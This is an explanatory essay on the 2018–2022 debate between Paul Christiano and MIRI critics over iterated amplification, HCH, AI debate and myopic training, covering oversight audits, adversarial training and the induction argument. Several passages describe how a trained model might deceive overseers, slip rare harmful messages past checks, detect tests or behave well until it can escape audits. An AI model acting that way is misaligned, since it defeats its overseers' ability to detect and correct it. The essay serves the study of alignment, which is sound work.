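# Pessimists' critiques of iterated amplification, debate and myopic training

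## Amplification, debate and myopic training, and the people who argued over them

AI alignment is the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. TIME defines it more loosely as ensuring that AI systems behave as their creators intend. Paul Christiano, the researcher whose proposals drew most of the criticism described here, uses the word to describe a system's aims, not its competence. An assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned in Christiano's sense if the assistant was trying to please that person. The fear behind the research is that a very capable system with other aims might mislead its operators or resist correction to pursue those aims.

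Between 2018 and 2022, Christiano and several others argued publicly with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, over whether ordinary machine learning could solve this problem. Plans that rely on ordinary machine learning are called prosaic alignment. In 2016 Christiano had used the word "prosaic" for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) that engineers might build with roughly the methods they already had and no new theory of how intelligence works. He put the chance of this above 10% and pointed out that researchers could start on the problem at once, because the learning algorithms already existed. Several people at MIRI thought that nobody was likely to align such a system, and that a much deeper understanding of intelligence had to come first.

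### Why people cannot simply check the work

A machine-learning model improves by using a training signal, a measure of how well it has just done. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. In Go, a program can count the score. For labelling photographs or driving, a person can supply the signal by demonstrating the task or rating the model's attempts. Nobody can do the same for setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. The paper calls these tasks "beyond human scale" because a single person can neither perform them nor take in enough of what the model sees to judge its performance.

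The difficulty appears even in Go when the score is hidden. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses the example of AlphaZero, a program that plays Go far better than any human. A person can't judge the quality of one of AlphaZero's moves without being about as strong a player.

One way to train a model towards a goal that is hard to measure is to wait for the results, for example by judging an economic policy on several years of growth, but the model would then learn very slowly. Another is to train on something measurable that usually goes along with the goal. User satisfaction is a fair proxy for long-term benefit to society until a model optimises it hard. Christiano and colleagues warn that the model may then keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce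 answers that people would rate highly, has the same problem because its training signal is only as good as the raters' judgement. Iterated amplification and debate are both attempts to improve that judgement.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano's central idea was to let the person who supplies the training signal get help from copies of the model being trained.

Suppose a town asks an engineer whether to replace its two ageing water plants with a single new one. She has one hour and ten copies of a model that answers questions of modest size about as well as she would after an hour's thought. She splits the question into ten subquestions, such as what repairs to each plant would cost, how demand will grow, and what happens to the supply if the new plant fails, and gives one to each copy. She spends her hour splitting the question and weighing the answers, so her verdict rests on about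 eleven hours of thought, ten from the copies and one of her own. This step, called amplification, lets a person, or later a model, answer harder questions by consulting many copies of an assistant.

Answering questions this way is also slow, since each answer requires a person and ten copies of the model. So the group answers several thousand questions, and a training run then teaches a new model to go straight from each question to the group's final answer without splitting the question up. This training step is called distillation. If distillation lost nothing, one run of the new model would be worth eleven hours of the engineer's thought. In the second round she takes on harder questions with ten copies of the new model, and the group's answers rest on 10 × 11 + 1 = 111 hours. A third round would bring the total to 1,111. After *n* rounds of amplification the total is 1 + 10 + … + 10ⁿ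 hours, and the engineer never spends more than one hour on a question.

These figures make the scheme look better than it is. Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, describes the cycle as two steps forward in amplification and one step back in distillation, so each new model is stronger than its predecessor but much weaker than the group that trained it. If the first distilled model were worth six hours instead of eleven, the second group would reach 61 hours instead of 111. The figures also measure hours rather than understanding. Ten people who each spend an hour on part of a problem may understand less than one person who spends ten hours on all of it, and much of the later argument was about this problem.

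In the notation of Christiano and colleagues, H is the human expert, X is the model, and Amplify^H(X) is the composite of H and several copies of X. Training runs continuously rather than in separate rounds. X begins by answering at random, so its help is useless and H can answer only the easiest questions. X learns to copy those answers. With X's help on easy questions, H can answer slightly harder ones, and X learns those in turn, so the answers it trains on are always modestly better than its own. To save human time, a further model, H′, learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and it generates most of the training data. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H. The tree of subquestions serves only to produce training data, and X can solve the problem in a completely different way.

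The procedure resembles the one DeepMind used for its Go program AlphaGo Zero, in which a search through possible moves improves on the network's first guess, and the network then learns to predict the search's result. But while the rules of Go determine who won, amplification has no external standard for a good answer. The only standard is implicit in how the person breaks questions up and puts the pieces together. Christiano hoped that a model trained this way would pick up the person's goals along with their abilities.

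The scheme therefore needs people who can divide a job into clear smaller ones and do the smallest ones unaided. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses the example of defending a computer network. A person must be able to divide this job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how these might interact, and must be able to do the smallest tasks, such as deciding whether a given line in a log file looks suspicious.

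The 2018 experiments tested neither ability. Christiano and colleagues used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 nodes and 128 one-way links, and a hand-written algorithm split the problems in place of a human. The models learned the tasks almost as fast as models trained directly on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. They needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while direct training needed tens of millions of solved problems. These results are decent evidence that the training loop can stay stable even though its target keeps changing. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, they provide no evidence about whether people can usefully decompose real problems.

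In Christiano's full plan, the group that each new model imitates also acts as its overseer, the person or amplified system that judges a model during training. The group rewards or penalises what the model does, and Zhu calls it a common misconception that the model merely copies the group. An overseer who sees only finished answers can miss a great deal, so Christiano wanted informed oversight, in which the overseer has enough insight into the model's reasoning to notice harmful side effects.

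One reason for wanting it is inner misalignment, in which a trained model pursues a goal other than the one it was trained on. Older texts call such a model, or a part of one, a "daemon". A model that earned approval throughout training might have learned to pursue approval itself, or something else that approval helped it achieve, and it could behave the same way in either case. The plan also relies on corrigibility, a system's disposition to accept and assist correction by its operators. Christiano expected corrigibility to be fairly easy to instil and to survive many rounds of training, for reasons his critics did not accept.

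### HCH

Both sides kept returning to HCH, an idealisation of amplification repeated without end and with unlimited resources. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, first published in January 2016, Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano, 2018) describes a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to consult. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. The name stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", and Yudkowsky suggested using a recursive acronym.

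The process never finishes if Hugh passes each question on unchanged, because nobody ever answers one. It can finish if he answers what he can and otherwise asks only smaller questions, so that answers return up the tree. Christiano accepted that without a restriction like this, the definition does not pick out a single system and might allow bad solutions.

A commenter on the post asked what a finite version could do with ten levels if each person had one day and ten queries. That tree would have 1,111,111,111 people doing about three million years of work in total, though no one would work for more than a day. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the members could pass pointers to one another, but added that "most people aren't so optimistic".

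The term "HCH" causes confusion because it has two meanings. Christiano came to distinguish this tree, "weak HCH", from a strong version in which the members can also talk to one another directly and write to a shared memory. According to Zhu, Christiano means the strong version when he says "HCH", while most other people mean the weak one. HCH serves as a standard for what a person's judgement would amount to after unlimited help and reflection, not as a blueprint for the trained model, and nothing in training forces a distilled model to think like a tree of people.

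### Debate and myopic training

Debate starts from the same shortage of competent judges. Irving and colleagues describe a zero-sum game in which two models answer the same question, then take turns making short statements until a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In one example, the models are asked where to go on holiday. The first says Alaska and the second says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the one line of argument that the models selected as strongest, not every consideration that bears on holidays. After training, the model can give its opening answer without a debate.

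Myopic training tries to produce a model that cares only about its immediate output and not about later consequences. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2021), explained that he meant an objective that concerns only the system's own action, not the action's effects on the world. His usual example is a model whose single goal is to produce the output closest to what HCH would produce. Such a model might reason at length about the distant future because HCH would, just as someone predicting a chess master's next move must look many moves ahead, even if they care only about predicting correctly. Hubinger thought such a model would have no incentive to deceive. His critics replied that far-sighted work requires far-sighted reasoning, whichever part of the system does it.

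### The participants

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, was the chief critic throughout. Nate Soares, its executive director in these years, shared most of his outlook and often restated it in other terms. MIRI had mostly researched what it called agent foundations, which covered mathematical questions about how an idealised reasoner should make decisions or handle uncertainty about logic. Christiano thought this work postponed the main difficulties, which he expected to reappear in any approach.

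Christiano did the early work on amplification at OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, in 2021. When the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) interviewed him that December, he was also on the board of Ought, a research non-profit that had been collecting evidence on how well people can break tasks into parts.

Hubinger is hard to place in one camp, because he was a researcher at MIRI at the time and also one of the most active designers of prosaic schemes. In November 2021 he defended one of those schemes against Yudkowsky. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, doubted that Yudkowsky's abstract account of goal-directed planning helped much in predicting how powerful AI would behave. He hoped for systems that learn from human feedback on bounded tasks, with some version of amplification supporting the feedback. Rohin Shah, of DeepMind, wrote a widely read newsletter on alignment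 research and had the last of the long 2021 conversations with Yudkowsky.

### The exchanges, 2018 to 2022

In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano (2018) offered money for arguments that his approach would fail. The largest award, $5,000, went to Wei Dai, an independent researcher, for a post and discussion about the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces.

Yudkowsky wrote his own critique on 16 March 2018, and MIRI published it in May as *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, with Christiano's replies set between the paragraphs. Yudkowsky was working from conversations and early descriptions of the scheme, seven months before the paper on amplification appeared, and he warned that his target might be "my own, potentially straw misunderstanding" of what Christiano had in mind. Some of his objections do concern details that Christiano had already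 dropped or never held. Christiano still called the difficulties legitimate and largely accepted Yudkowsky's account of them.

Two of Yudkowsky's terms in that text recur in everything that followed. The X-and-only-X problem is the difficulty of checking that an output was optimised only for X, even when it is easy to check that it does X. For example, one can run a program to see that it solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to establish that the program does not also manipulate the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. A pivotal act is an action large enough to stop others from building unaligned AI. Yudkowsky used it to test whether a scheme was worth having, because he thought a system too weak for any such act would leave the world as endangered as before.

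Alex Zhu's FAQ on Christiano's agenda followed in mid-2018. Zhu had found the agenda very confusing and checked his understanding with Christiano many times. Christiano asked for corrections to serious errors in earlier drafts and endorsed the final text as a reasonable representation of his views. The FAQ is therefore a better guide than Yudkowsky's critique to what Christiano was proposing that year, though parts of it remain Zhu's own reconstruction, and he marks several places where he was still confused.

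The next exchange came nearly three years later, on 1–3 March 2021, when Yudkowsky and Hubinger commented on a draft by Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra wanted researchers to practise on models that already contained more knowledge of some narrow subject, such as medicine, than their human raters had. By then both sides could point to a real system, OpenAI's 2020 large language model GPT-3. Yudkowsky's main complaint was that nobody knew what GPT-3 was thinking.

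The longest exchange took place in chat rooms from September to November 2021. MIRI published the logs "deliberately highly unedited", so they are a good record of what people thought but are unlikely to contain anyone's most careful argument. Ngo and Yudkowsky began on 5 September by discussing the difficulty of alignment. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued from mid-September, mostly about how suddenly AI would become powerful, and returned to the subject in October and November. Shah and Yudkowsky talked from 6 to 14 November. Two days later, Hubinger posted his case for prosaic alignment, and the dispute over myopia took place in the comments.

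In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect that AGI would kill everyone. Christiano (2022) replied on 19 June in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He began with nineteen points of agreement, including that no existing plan for alignment was particularly likely to work without a lot of iteration and modification. He then set out his disagreements at greater length, but he described them as "mostly stated without argument", so the reply is better evidence of his views at the time than of who was right.

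## The proponents' case: alignment kept at every step

Near the start of the critique that MIRI published in 2018, Yudkowsky pointed out that a group whose members all mean well can still do harm, and said he expected Christiano to agree. Christiano, who had never claimed otherwise, replied that he was making a different argument: "Unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens". He thought unalignment resulted from particular optimisation pressures, which a designer could try to keep out.

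A process exerts optimisation pressure when it searches through many possibilities and keeps those that score well. Suppose the engineer with the water plants collected a thousand reports and kept the one she found most convincing. Her search would favour persuasive reports, including some that persuade her of something false. If she instead gives ten copies of a model one honest subquestion each and weighs their answers, nothing in the procedure selects for persuasion. The copies may be wrong about the cost of repairs, but they have no systematic tendency to work against her.

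Christiano's plan was to build weak agents that do no harmful optimisation internally, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat.

### The shape of the argument

The plan has the form of a mathematical induction, which shows that something is true at the first step of a sequence and that each step passes it on to the next. Call the first model A₀. Each later model comes from amplifying its predecessor and distilling the result:

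Aₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(Aₙ))

The base case is that A₀ is useful and does no harmful optimisation. Zhu, in *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, imagines a question-answering system that has learned from all of Wikipedia. Its makers limit how long it can think about a question, so that it can't do anything dangerous that its overseer would fail to recognise. They train it on short-term approval, roughly the rating from one to five that a person would give each action. Such a system only needs to know that people strongly disapprove of attempts to kill or manipulate them, which is much easier to learn than a detailed grasp of human values.

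The amplification step must guarantee that a group of copies of Aₙ is more capable than Aₙ alone and still does no harmful optimisation. The distillation step must guarantee that the new model keeps some of that added capability and develops no aims of its own during training.

Zhu concedes that if well-meaning assistants delegate to one another through a hundred layers, the last may have a very distorted idea of what the operator wanted. Christiano therefore wanted the induction to preserve corrigibility, meaning that each model should be cautious about whether it is really helping and should ask its overseer when it is unsure. He expected this caution to reinforce itself from round to round.

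Christiano also separated competence from alignment. Yudkowsky worried that an imperfect imitation of a good person might lose the person's goodness as well as other details. Christiano answered that his imitations would "mess up all over the place", but that he aimed to arrange training so that even a much less intelligent copy would not be hostile. If he was right, losses in distillation make the scheme less capable but not more dangerous. This holds only if the training process adds no harmful optimisation, so most of his technical work went into the two steps where such optimisation could enter.

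### Combining copies without adding new aims

One reader of the 2018 exchange accused Christiano of wilful blindness, arguing that even ordinary employees pursue their own interests, so there is obviously pressure towards misalignment. Christiano replied that he aimed to remove that pressure and did not claim to have done so. He added that human employees are a poor comparison because evolution has given them interests of their own.

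He then listed three ways harmful optimisation could enter a group of copies. The members might deliberately run a powerful search to stay competitive, and be unable to align what it found. As members pass messages to one another, ideas that spread easily might multiply whether or not they are true or useful. Or a member might occasionally start pursuing a harmful goal, at random or because of something it had read. He thought there were plausible approaches to all three, and had worked out the most detail for the last.

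Random failures are a serious problem because amplification multiplies them. If each of the engineer's ten copies has a 1% chance of turning against her, and one bad copy is enough to spoil the answer, the group fails almost 10% of the time. If the distilled model inherits that rate, the next group of ten fails about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Reliability amplification is Christiano's name for combining several copies that usually behave well into a group that does so more reliably. In a version he described in 2016, three copies discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and they vote on which proposals are acceptable. If one copy is bad, the other two have to recognise the better proposals. If they always can, the vote goes wrong only when at least two copies fail together, which happens about 0.03% of the time if each copy fails 1% of the time. That 33-fold improvement more than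 offsets the tenfold loss from amplification.

Christiano set out several conditions for this best case. Sound copies must be able to agree. If a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random and can't recognise the merits of another's choice, voting can't push the failure rate below 1%. The copies must also be about equally capable, since a malicious copy that was much more capable could steer two ordinary ones. They also have less time for the question itself, because they spend some of it arguing. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagined that on one day in a million a copy of himself feels an irresistible urge to destroy the world. He thought an ensemble could probably reduce that to one day in a billion.

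Voting doesn't help when the same input makes every copy fail. Christiano's example was an agent that fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". Three copies that read it will all fail, and anyone who knows the phrase can cause the failure at will. Security amplification is meant to make such inputs harder to find.

His proposed method, meta-execution, splits up the input as well as the work, so no copy reads the whole sentence. One copy sees a single word and answers questions about it, and others assemble the meaning from those answers without seeing the words side by side. The copies also behave somewhat randomly. An attacker therefore has to engineer a situation in which the group is likely to produce the phrase internally, instead of just sending it.

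This is a clever defense against magic phrases but a less convincing one against arguments. A sufficiently persuasive bad argument might look sound both to the copy that evaluates it and to every copy that reviews the evaluation. Christiano saw this possibility and was unsure whether such an argument would count as bad. He later added a note that meta-execution could not work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible. Even if it succeeded completely, it would remove only the weaknesses inherited from the original human, not those that machine learning introduces.

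### An overseer stronger than its pupil

The distillation step is dangerous because training is a powerful search for whatever earns approval, and a model could earn approval by deceiving the overseer. Christiano's main defence was to ensure the overseer is always more capable than the model it is training.

In the water-plant example, a group equivalent to eleven hours of thought trains and judges a model equivalent to six, and ten copies of that model then form a stronger group that trains the next model. A person never has to judge a vastly superior mind unaided. Christiano thought that even if amplification failed, the gap between the overseer and the model need not be large, because engineers will have a slightly weaker system before they have a stronger one and can use it to help train the stronger one. Amplification is meant to make the overseer stronger than the model it trains.

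Even a stronger overseer could miss something like the hidden phone signals in Yudkowsky's Rubik's Cube example if it saw only the finished work. To make informed oversight possible, Christiano suggested that the model could share part of its network with a second system trained to explain the model's actions. The overseer would need to understand only enough of the computation to recognise such side effects.

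Zhu compares the overseer to a meticulous boss who questions an employee about every line of a report and penalises answers that don't hold up. He admits there is no guarantee that a model's explanations match its actual reasoning, but he expects honesty to be the easiest way to earn reward, because a thorough enough overseer would find inconsistencies in an elaborate lie. This holds only while lying well is harder than checking well, and the scheme is designed to keep it that way.

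Thorough questioning by a large group takes far too much work to apply to every action, so the overseer would question randomly chosen actions and impose a very large penalty for any subversion it found. William Saunders worked out how large the penalty must be in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. If a forbidden action gains the model one unit of reward and questioning catches it one time in a thousand, the penalty must exceed a thousand units for the action to lose reward on average. The penalty must be inversely proportional to the chance of detection, a principle Saunders takes from Jeremy Bentham's writing on punishment.

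The calculation covers only actions that the model knows are forbidden and that the audit has some chance of catching. If the audit can never recognise some kind of subversion, no penalty is large enough to deter it. Zhu's version also assumes that the model anticipates the penalty and cares about avoiding it. That fits a reward-seeking model, but a model with other aims might behave well until it could escape the audits.

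### Training for the worst case

Random audits and ratings measure how a model usually behaves. But a model that failed just once could disable the people who would have corrected it, so Christiano also wanted training that targets the worst case. He limited this to what he called malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do harm. The scheme can tolerate many benign failures, such as a bad translation or a wrong estimate.

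In early 2018 Christiano described three possible techniques. The first is adversarial training, in which another system searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and training then corrects the behaviour. The search may miss some of these inputs. Christiano gave an example in which each failure takes twice as long to find as the last, so that the *N*th takes 2ᴺ seconds. The thirtieth would take 34 years to find, but it might still occur in the real world.

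The second technique, verification, tries to prove that no input leads to bad behaviour. The proof needs a precise definition of bad behaviour, which nobody can write down. Christiano hoped that a slow, trusted model of the overseer could be used in place of that definition, so that each round of amplification would provide the standard for checking the next model.

The third is transparency, or looking inside the model to see what it is computing. Christiano's argument for optimism was that training improves only the parts of a network that affect its performance on the training examples. A part that never does anything on those examples has had no chance to become intelligent, so an intelligent plan to do harm must use parts that were active in training. Researchers could therefore look for them in the model's behaviour on training data instead of examining every possible input. Christiano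 called this reasoning extremely subtle and easy to get wrong. He also warned against training repeatedly on whatever failures were found through transparency, since this might remove the ones that people can understand and leave the rest. A project that was unsure of its methods and found even one potential catastrophe this way should treat it as a near miss and seriously rethink its approach.

Yudkowsky's favourite argument that such training would fail was a comparison with human evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who mostly want other things. Christiano didn't think the comparison showed much about how hard the problem was, because nothing in evolution was aimed at preventing that outcome. Human trainers could create situations in which the intended goal and its likely substitutes call for different actions, or in which the model appears to be unobserved. This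 is a fair reply to the claim that training inevitably has the same result as evolution, but it doesn't show that the precautions would work on a model that can recognise a test.

Rohin Shah was somewhat optimistic about informed oversight if it came with strong tools for reading a model's internals. In a newsletter summary quoted under the MIRI exchange, he was much less hopeful if the plan also needed verification, which he doubted would scale that far.

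Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later tested adversarial training on a small problem. It trained a filter to reject story continuations in which someone gets hurt, then attacked the filter using unaided people, people with a rewriting tool, and automatic paraphrasing. Training on the successful attacks made the filter more robust to all three without making it worse on ordinary stories. Redwood afterwards called the tone of its summary "overly positive" given its "somewhat weak results". The experiment supports the claim that adversarial training helps, but Christiano's induction requires training that eliminates all catastrophic failures.

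### Wei Dai's missing guarantee

In the discussion of Zhu's FAQ, Wei Dai questioned whether the induction would be valid even if every part worked as described. Christiano had asked for two guarantees about each model. The performance guarantee is that it does well on average over the tasks it faces, and the control guarantee is that it never works against its operators on any input. Dai pointed out that Amplify(Aₙ) satisfying both does not ensure that the next model will.

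The group has to notice any harmful optimisation that distillation introduces, but it could do well on average and still miss some obscure kind. The control guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it covers only the group's own behaviour, not its ability to detect harmful behaviour in another model. Dai therefore proposed a third guarantee, that the group can detect every violation of the control guarantee in a class of models that includes all the later ones. The group would also have to detect any loss of this ability in those models, since each model helps to oversee its successor.

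Christiano replied that the group can train on detection, with a task something like "find an input on which the new model behaves malignly". He said that this literal wording would not work and that finding a version that did was a research goal. Dai then described a group that could vet every model except the one it was training. Christiano answered that about half of the group's tasks would concern that model, so a group that failed on it could not be doing well on average. The group could also repeat the test, and failing one test in ten is very different from approving a model that misbehaves on a tenth of its inputs.

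Repetition helps only if the failures don't all come together. Christiano relied on results from online learning, the theory of systems that keep training as new tasks arrive. These results limit how many more mistakes a learner makes than the best model in some comparison class. For *T* tasks the limit typically grows with √*T*, so, leaving out constants, a million tasks allow about a thousand extra mistakes, or one per thousand tasks. But as Dai observed, the theorem allows all thousand to come in a row. Christiano accepted this and said the group would then have to run 1,001 tests, probably still a tiny fraction of all the training.

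Dai's last worry was that if the world changed after training, the remaining mistakes might surface when human feedback was far too slow to correct them. Christiano agreed that a deployed system could perform arbitrarily badly until it received new data, and that new data generally comes too late after a catastrophe. He hoped to limit the human contribution to answering very simple questions that would stay the same as the world changed, or to remove it altogether. He gave this a better than even chance, assuming amplification worked at all.

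I think the reply does answer the logical objection, but at the price of a large assumption.

The group no longer needs a separate guarantee that detection is perfect, but some learnable model must be able to detect malign behaviour well. Christiano wrote that "we are just screwed anyway" if there is no way to certify that a model is safe.

### The problems Christiano called open

Zhu lists four problems that Christiano himself considered the most important ones left in 2018:

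- **Worst-case guarantees:** how to make oversight reliable enough that distillation never produces a model with hostile aims.
- **Transparent cognition:** how to extract useful information from a network's internal workings, such as the concepts and facts it has learned.
- **Formalising corrigibility:** how to define the property precisely enough to prove that training reaches it and stays there.
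- **Aligned amplification:** how to combine copies without introducing new failures, and whether every important task can be split up safely.

These problems cover the amplification step, the distillation step and the property that both are supposed to preserve. The induction was therefore a plan for a proof, and none of its main lemmas had been established. Zhu describes the agenda as "not very close" to completion and says that people often mistook Christiano's optimism about solving these problems for a claim to have solved them. He adds that some of the problems might need substantial progress on the kind of mathematical research that MIRI was doing, which narrows the disagreement between the two camps.

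### What became of the agenda

Christiano expected early evidence on the fourth problem. In the comments on the MIRI exchange, he hoped for good demonstrations, within a year or two, that people could break hard technical tasks into tiny pieces. When a reader asked about them two years later, he said he was happy with the overall progress but that it was "much slower than I had hoped".

He went on to run OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to AXRP. By 2021, he was doing more theoretical work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). He would propose a training method, look for any plausible story in which it led to serious misalignment, and change the method until he could find none. He estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a method that survived this test.

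Amplification began with the question of how people can train systems whose work they can't evaluate. Researchers now study that question in a wider field called scalable oversight. They still cite the 2018 papers on amplification and debate among the field's starting points, but they can use AI to help a human judge without accepting the inductive argument.

ARC's current research is closer to the problem of worst-case guarantees. ARC aims to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model to lower that estimate. An adversarial search reveals little if bad inputs are too rare to find, but an estimate based on the model's structure could in principle account for a danger that no test had triggered. ARC reports that its agenda has developed considerably over about 15 months and now includes many concrete technical problems.

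## The pessimists' case: no version of the scheme meets all its conditions

Yudkowsky accepted that Christiano could often answer a single objection, but complained that the answers did not fit together. In the critique that MIRI published in 2018, he described raising a difficulty and getting a reply that dealt with part of it but made some other difficulty worse. He could see no "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" at which the whole scheme worked.

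The variables include how exactly a model imitates people, how powerful it must be to do so, how long each imitated person works, and how much human effort and computation the training takes. Yudkowsky thought, for example, that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do nice things. But a model needs many examples to imitate, and nobody could collect enough if each took a person a month. As Yudkowsky understood it, Christiano therefore limited each person to a day, but Yudkowsky doubted that people working for so short a time could do difficult work together. Exactness raised a similar problem, because only an extremely powerful AI could produce a perfect copy of a good person, which would have no hidden aims. A weaker AI could produce a rougher copy, but that copy might have them.

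### A million predictors

Yudkowsky put a number on one of these trade-offs. An AI might be clever enough to imitate people but might not do so honestly. He recalled Christiano suggesting that, to address this, a project could train a million different predictors of human behaviour, enough for at least one to aim only to predict faithfully. When the predictors disagreed, the project would ask a real person and discard the predictors that did badly. This might solve the problem of trust, but it would multiply the computation by a million.

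It might also take an enormous amount of human work. Yudkowsky imagined a group whose members exchange a quadrillion messages, and a dishonest predictor that gives each of a billion of those messages a one-in-a-million chance of being replaced by a harmful one. About a thousand harmful messages would get through. The predictor would be almost impossible to catch, because it would rate what a real person writes as only 0.0001% less likely than an honest predictor would. Each comparison with a real person multiplies the odds on the dishonest predictor by 0.999999, so a million comparisons multiply them by

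0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1/*e* ≈ 0.37

Seven million comparisons cut the odds about a thousandfold. But among a million predictors, some dishonest ones would gain a thousandfold advantage through lucky bets, so Yudkowsky doubled the figure to 14 million. Each comparison takes a person a day of thought, so 14 million would take about 38,000 years. He suspected that the project would need that much thought for every dishonest predictor, though he said he could be wrong.

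Christiano guessed that a fixed number of samples per bad predictor would be enough under plausible assumptions. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal. But he had offered the predictors as only one of three possible approaches and had since become pessimistic about them, partly because even a million might be too few. He now put more hope in adversarial training, verification and transparency.

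The calculation therefore counts against a version of the plan that Christiano had already given up, but it illustrates Yudkowsky's complaint. Dropping the predictors removed the millionfold overhead, but the plan then depended on three techniques that nobody had shown could certify a powerful model.

### What Yudkowsky would have had to believe

Yudkowsky listed the things he would need to believe before he took a practical interest in the scheme. In plain words, they were:

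1. Before someone else's unaligned AI ends the world, researchers can build AI powerful enough to imitate people with some tolerable degree of error, and then to imitate groups of those imitations.
2. Both sorts of imitation reliably keep the goodness of the original people, in spite of the errors.
3. The groups are intelligent enough to carry out a pivotal act, their members' good intentions govern what the whole group does, and this is still true after a model has learned to imitate the group.
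4. Researchers can either trust a single AI of that power to imitate faithfully, or get faithful imitation from many AIs that they mostly do not trust.

Yudkowsky asked why researchers, if they could trust a single powerful AI to imitate faithfully, wouldn't use the same method to align a powerful AGI directly. He also ruled out any method that used untrusted AIs and depended on impossibly large tables giving the probability of every message a person might send. Such a method could depend on a trusted AI judge only if somebody explained where the judge would come from.

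The scheme would also have to work with very few people. Yudkowsky suggested that a project might be able to vet 100 people, though he thought even that was a lot to ask. If each worked 250 days a year, they would produce 25,000 day-long samples annually and would need 560 years to produce 14 million. He would allow millions of samples, but not billions, if someone could show him how to get trustworthy work from mostly unvetted people and how to run such a project politically. He did not believe that good and trustworthy governments would carry it out.

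Finally, slowing a project down by a factor of about 20 would be acceptable, but a factor of a million would not. Yudkowsky didn't think any project could get a millionfold advantage over its rivals. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of a September 2021 chat with anonymous invitees, he expected another group to build unaligned AGI between three months and two years after the first group could. If a careless rival needs a month to train a system, a project with the same hardware would need 20 months with a twentyfold slowdown and about 83,000 years with a millionfold one. Twenty months fits within a two-year lead but not a three-month one.

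Christiano was stricter. He thought "even a 10x slowdown is almost totally doomed", probably because he and Yudkowsky wanted different things from a safe method. Yudkowsky imagined one leading project that could use some of its lead for safety and then carry out a pivotal act. The stated aim in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* is to build assistants that remain competitive with unaligned AI, and competing developers would be tempted to abandon a method that slowed them down tenfold. Later in 2018, in his comments on the FAQ, Yudkowsky also used a limit of ten times the computing power.

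The slow group of people and models does not by itself exceed this limit. When a reader of the MIRI exchange worried about the group's speed, Christiano answered that the group was never meant to be competitive, because the distilled model would do the work. The group's inefficiency mainly affects how many rounds of training are needed. The twofold overhead in the 2018 toy experiments is well within either man's limit, but those experiments left out the audits and worst-case training that the full plan requires.

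Yudkowsky worried that the conditions about people and slowdown would make the dispute look political, and he wanted to argue about the technical ones first. Christiano agreed that the disagreement was almost entirely technical and said that needing a million people would not be a dealbreaker.

The scheme needs all four conditions to hold, so a critic only has to show that one fails. The second and fourth assume that safety comes from faithful imitation, but Christiano relied on oversight. His version would instead require that the overseer can detect harmful optimisation and that training can make the model reliable in the worst case. He said he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if either proved impossible. This change answers some of Yudkowsky's objections, but leaves several unsolved problems that all have to be solved at once.

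### Does the scheme need an aligned superintelligence first?

Yudkowsky summed up his objections by saying that the scheme could not produce an aligned powerful AGI "unless you already have an aligned superintelligence". He argued that an AI that could imitate people perfectly would have to be superintelligent, and that a project would need it before amplification could begin. The project would already have solved the problem if it could align that AI, and would otherwise be relying on a dangerous system to carry out its safety plan.

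He thought a less ambitious start would not help much. Even an AI that imitated a person of below-average intelligence for a single day, well enough for the copies to work safely in large groups, would be clever enough to do things without its makers noticing. They could isolate it and forbid it to choose which questions to ask people, but it would then have to learn from whatever examples it was given, which would worsen the shortage of human samples.

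Christiano did not think perfect imitation was plausible either. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, imitation mainly serves to get each new model started, and most of the assurance comes from training the model under oversight. The first model is the restricted question-answering system described earlier, and each later model is only somewhat stronger than the one before, so if this works, nobody has to start with a superintelligence.

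In his comments on the FAQ, Yudkowsky argued that a weak starting point would not solve the problem. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network slightly to reduce its errors. Gradient descent has no aims of its own, so he was willing to treat it as neutral. But he expected it to produce models that mostly did what their trainers wanted, with odd exceptions, which he called "squiggles", on inputs that looked ordinary. He argued that such a model would not be neutral when it helped to train its successor. It would also need to be very capable, he thought, because a person with an IQ of 100 could not build an aligned person with an IQ of 140 even in a thousand years.

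The IQ comparison is weaker than it looks, because in Christiano's scheme gradient descent finds the successor model and the overseers only have to judge it. Christiano did agree that this model had to work, and that handing later training to an AGI would not make up for a bad one.

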